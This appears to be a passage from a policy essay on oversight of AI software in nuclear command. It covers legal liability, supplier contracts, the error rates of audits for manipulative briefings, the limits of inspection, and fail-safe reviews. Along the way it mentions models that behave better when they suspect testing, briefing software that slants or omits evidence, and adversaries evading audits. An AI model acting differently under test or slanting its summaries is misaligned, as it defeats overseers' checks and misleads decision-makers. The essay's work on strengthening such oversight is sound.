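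The earlier illustrative statute avoids most of this difficulty because it punishes attempts to influence a decision, as the American law on letters to jurors does. Prosecutors would have to prove only what the person did and knew. The effect on the decision would matter mainly if a victim sought compensation.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

A president who gives a mistaken order is the person least likely to face a court. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for exercising their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. The illustrative statute does not punish an officer who unknowingly forwards a slanted summary. A foreign intelligence officer may be guilty but can avoid trial by staying in their own country.

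At a February 2026 roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants suggested that the US government should rely partly on existing corporate and tort law to influence AI companies. Tort law lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness, but it is weak against military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that military contractors are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

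The last condition rewards suppliers who report a known slant but does nothing to make them look for one, because a company that never tests its software for omissions has no known slant to report. A statute or contract would therefore need to require the tests as well as the warning.

Holding a state responsible is harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and five of the nine nuclear-armed states can veto action by the UN Security Council. In practice the victim has to impose its own penalty. In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions on two Russian intelligence agencies over interference in that year's election. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Russia had tried to influence the 2020 election too. A stronger penalty might be to suspend some cooperation, but suspending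 missile-launch notifications or a hotline would make war by mistake more likely.

### Why enforcement has to come before a crisis

The threat of punishment after nuclear use would deter very little, partly because the courts, the evidence and the defendants might not survive. A commander who believes that missiles will land in 15 minutes is unlikely to be thinking about prison, and the threat of prison cannot deter an honest mistake. Shanahan (2026) warns in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that "there may not be a second chance" after some failures.

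Companies also have reason to discount the threat of liability because they cannot lose more than they own. Suppose a supplier worth $10 billion has a flaw in its briefing software that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year. Even if a court would take everything the company owned, its expected loss is only $1 million a year. If finding the flaw costs $5 million a year, liability alone gives the company no financial reason to look. Yet if such a launch would kill 50 million people, the flaw causes an expected 5,000 deaths a year. A contract that withheld a $20 million payment until the software passed its tests would give the company an immediate financial reason to look for the flaw.

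The useful penalties are modest ones that take effect in peacetime and don't require proof that anyone nearly started a war. A defence ministry can refuse to pay for untested software, withdraw a model that repeatedly leaves out evidence, or revoke the security clearance of someone who hid a fault. An inspector can also stop an office from using a tool for nuclear briefings until it keeps proper logs.

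This approach relies heavily on testing, which has limits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that current certification procedures, designed for conventional systems, offer little guidance on AI. Shanahan thinks exercises are crucial but insufficient, because no simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This weakens pre-deployment tests, because a model may behave better in them than in service. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking the software after the military starts using it.

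### What an audit would find

Suppose 1 briefing in 1,000 is manipulative, and an audit catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 briefings.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All briefings | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged briefings, about 4.5 per cent, are manipulative. Most flags are false alarms because manipulative briefings are rare. A pass is much more reliable, since only about 1 in 20,000 of the briefings that pass is manipulative.

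An office that produced ten briefings a day would receive about 76 flags a year, of which three or four would be correct. If each flag triggered an investigation of the officer who signed the briefing, dozens of honest people would be suspected every year. Their colleagues would soon resent the audit or write briefings to avoid being flagged. Commanders might also lose faith in the software. In the exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues, players already had more confidence in human advisers than in machines.

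The review should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look at the original data, and keep the flag out of personnel files. A second, independent check with the same error rates would also flag about 90 of the 95 manipulative briefings but only 40 of the 1,998 honest ones, so 69 per cent of the twice-flagged briefings would be manipulative. However, requiring both flags would mean missing about ten manipulative briefings instead of five. The benefit would mostly disappear if both checks used the same model.

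Auditors can also look for a pattern across briefings instead of judging each one alone. Suppose they find 20 minor errors in a system's summaries, each of which could be innocent. If 18 of them make an attack look more likely, the system probably has a slant. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, 18 or more would point toward an attack only about once in 5,000 times. The military could withdraw the software on this evidence without accusing anyone.

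There is no time for any of this during an attack warning. Staff could show the president the original sensor readings beside a flagged summary, but withholding the summary would be a mistake because the flag is wrong 19 times out of 20. The assumed rates are also optimistic. An audit might catch 95 per cent of the tricks it was designed to detect, but far fewer of those an intelligence service had devised to evade it.

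### Why states cannot inspect each other's software

A government that audits its own briefings has access to the software and data, but a rival does not. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country does not divert material from its civilian nuclear programme to weapons. In arms control, rivals check whether each other's military forces comply with an agreed limit. An agreement about nuclear briefings would need arms-control verification, because the software belongs to the military.

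Arms control has mostly limited things that inspectors can see or measure. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will produce a harmful output.

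Secrecy is the first obstacle to inspecting NC3 software. To find out whether a system's briefings are slanted, an inspector would have to see what sensor data goes in and what the president reads. That access would reveal how well the state can detect an attack and how its leader would decide to respond, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

Software is also much easier to alter than a missile silo. A state can install a different model minutes after the inspectors leave, or keep the same model and change its instructions. Lin adds that a determined adversary could easily disguise the purpose of a piece of code.

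An inspection could make the inspected state less safe. An inspector who discovered that a certain pattern of radar echoes confused the warning software would have found a fault worth fixing, but also a way to hide an attack or fake one. A more thorough inspection would be more useful to an enemy. Nuclear states would probably refuse inspections for this reason alone.

Wehsener and colleagues mention zero-knowledge methods, which can prove a statement about a program without revealing the program. In principle, a state could use one to show that an approved model had produced a certain output, but not that the president had read that output rather than another system's.

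Breaches of a promise not to forge warnings or tamper with a rival's sensors are easier to detect. The victim can search its own network for evidence, without access to the other side's network and without opening its own to outsiders. It still has to work out who was responsible.

### What governments can do without inspections

The most developed alternative is the fail-safe review, a periodic examination of a state's nuclear systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has held workshops on the idea with experts and officials from Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan. Its paper *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that a state can conduct such a review without an agreement with other states.

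According to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. An independent commission conducted the first between 1990 and 1992. Its recommendations led to at least one change, when the navy added coded locks to the Trident missiles on its submarines in the late 1990s. Congress ordered the second in its defence act for 2022. In both cases the reviewers had access to secret information but did not belong to the nuclear forces, which gave them some independence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the second review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, although Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results.

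Other states have partial equivalents. France separates the officials who control the security of its weapons from those who would carry out an order, and the government reports to parliament on these arrangements. Britain has a secretive group that monitors and audits weaknesses in its nuclear deterrent.

A review would have to change to cover AI influence. The first American commission examined protection against unauthorised use and the reliable execution of authorised orders. An order from a president deceived by a slanted briefing is still authorised, so a review with the same terms could find nothing wrong. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new generation of reviews that take account of AI. It warned that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave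 largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that governments can adequately test the technology. A review confined to the launch system would also miss AI's uses in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support.

A government can ignore a review's findings and keep them secret. Kimball wants military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A short public statement that reviewers had checked the briefing software, and when, would reveal little but would let a legislature ask why a review was overdue.

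Governments could also make declarations. In February, the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a statement by five organisations and many former officials, urged the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to jointly endorse fail-safe measures around that year's review conference. The conference ended in May without an agreed document. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. It would be almost impossible to show that either side had broken such a vague promise. A declaration that staff must always show the president any conflicting sensor data would be easier to test, because a retired officer or a leaked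 manual could contradict it.

States could share their testing methods without sharing their software. Wehsener and colleagues report that technical experts thought common standards were possible without revealing sensitive methods. For example, two rivals might agree on how to test whether a summary omits a conflicting sensor, using invented data, and then each run the test at home. Neither could be sure that the other had run it honestly, but both would know what a competent test looked like. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, the Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has proposed that the two countries exchange information on safety incidents, evaluation methods and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system.

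Incident notices have made the most diplomatic progress. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. In the announcements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House referred to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", and Beijing to "AI incidents". Neither announcement defines an incident, so it is unclear whether either side would have to report a suspected forgery in its warning network. A government might hesitate to report one anyway, because the notice would reveal a weakness. The channel would be most useful if the two sides agreed in advance on a few events to report, such as a false launch warning that had reached senior commanders.

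### Whether an unverified rule is worth having

Lin concludes from the problems of inspection that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable" and that states should not rely on one. They would also have to give up useful capabilities without knowing whether a rival had done the same. Lin expects more from limits that a state imposes on itself, and considers an application less risky if it meets more of these conditions:

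- mistakes would have minor consequences
- companies already use something similar
- people have time to review the output
- there is a clear right answer to compare it with
- the rest of the system works if the AI fails
- someone could prevent the worst results of a failure

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of the conditions in Lin's test, but software that recommends a response to an attack warning meets almost none, since the president has only minutes to review the recommendation and cannot recall a missile. The test therefore supports a strict rule for launch advice and a lenient one for maintenance, and neither rule requires a treaty.

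One reply is that imperfect verification can still be useful. Panda and McKeon advise against designing verification around worst cases and argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Wehsener and colleagues see considerable obstacles to full arms control but propose smaller measures, from a public statement by an official to shared testing standards with inspections.

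A stronger reply is that a rule can change what an armed force does even if no foreigner can check it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, says the effects of military AI depend more on training, doctrine and routine than on any single model. Once a ministry's contracts require systems to show conflicting readings, suppliers build displays that show them and instructors teach crews to expect them. A later leader could reverse this, but would have to change manuals and retrain people, some of whom would object. The analysis adds that commercial testing standards are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing a secret programme.

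The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then secretly built a vast biological weapons programme because it expected a military advantage. A state gains no such advantage by misleading its own president, so it has good reason to follow rules on honest briefings even if its rivals do not. A government might, however, expect to gain from secretly forging the warnings a rival receives. Its main reason for restraint would be the fear that the rival would believe them and launch.
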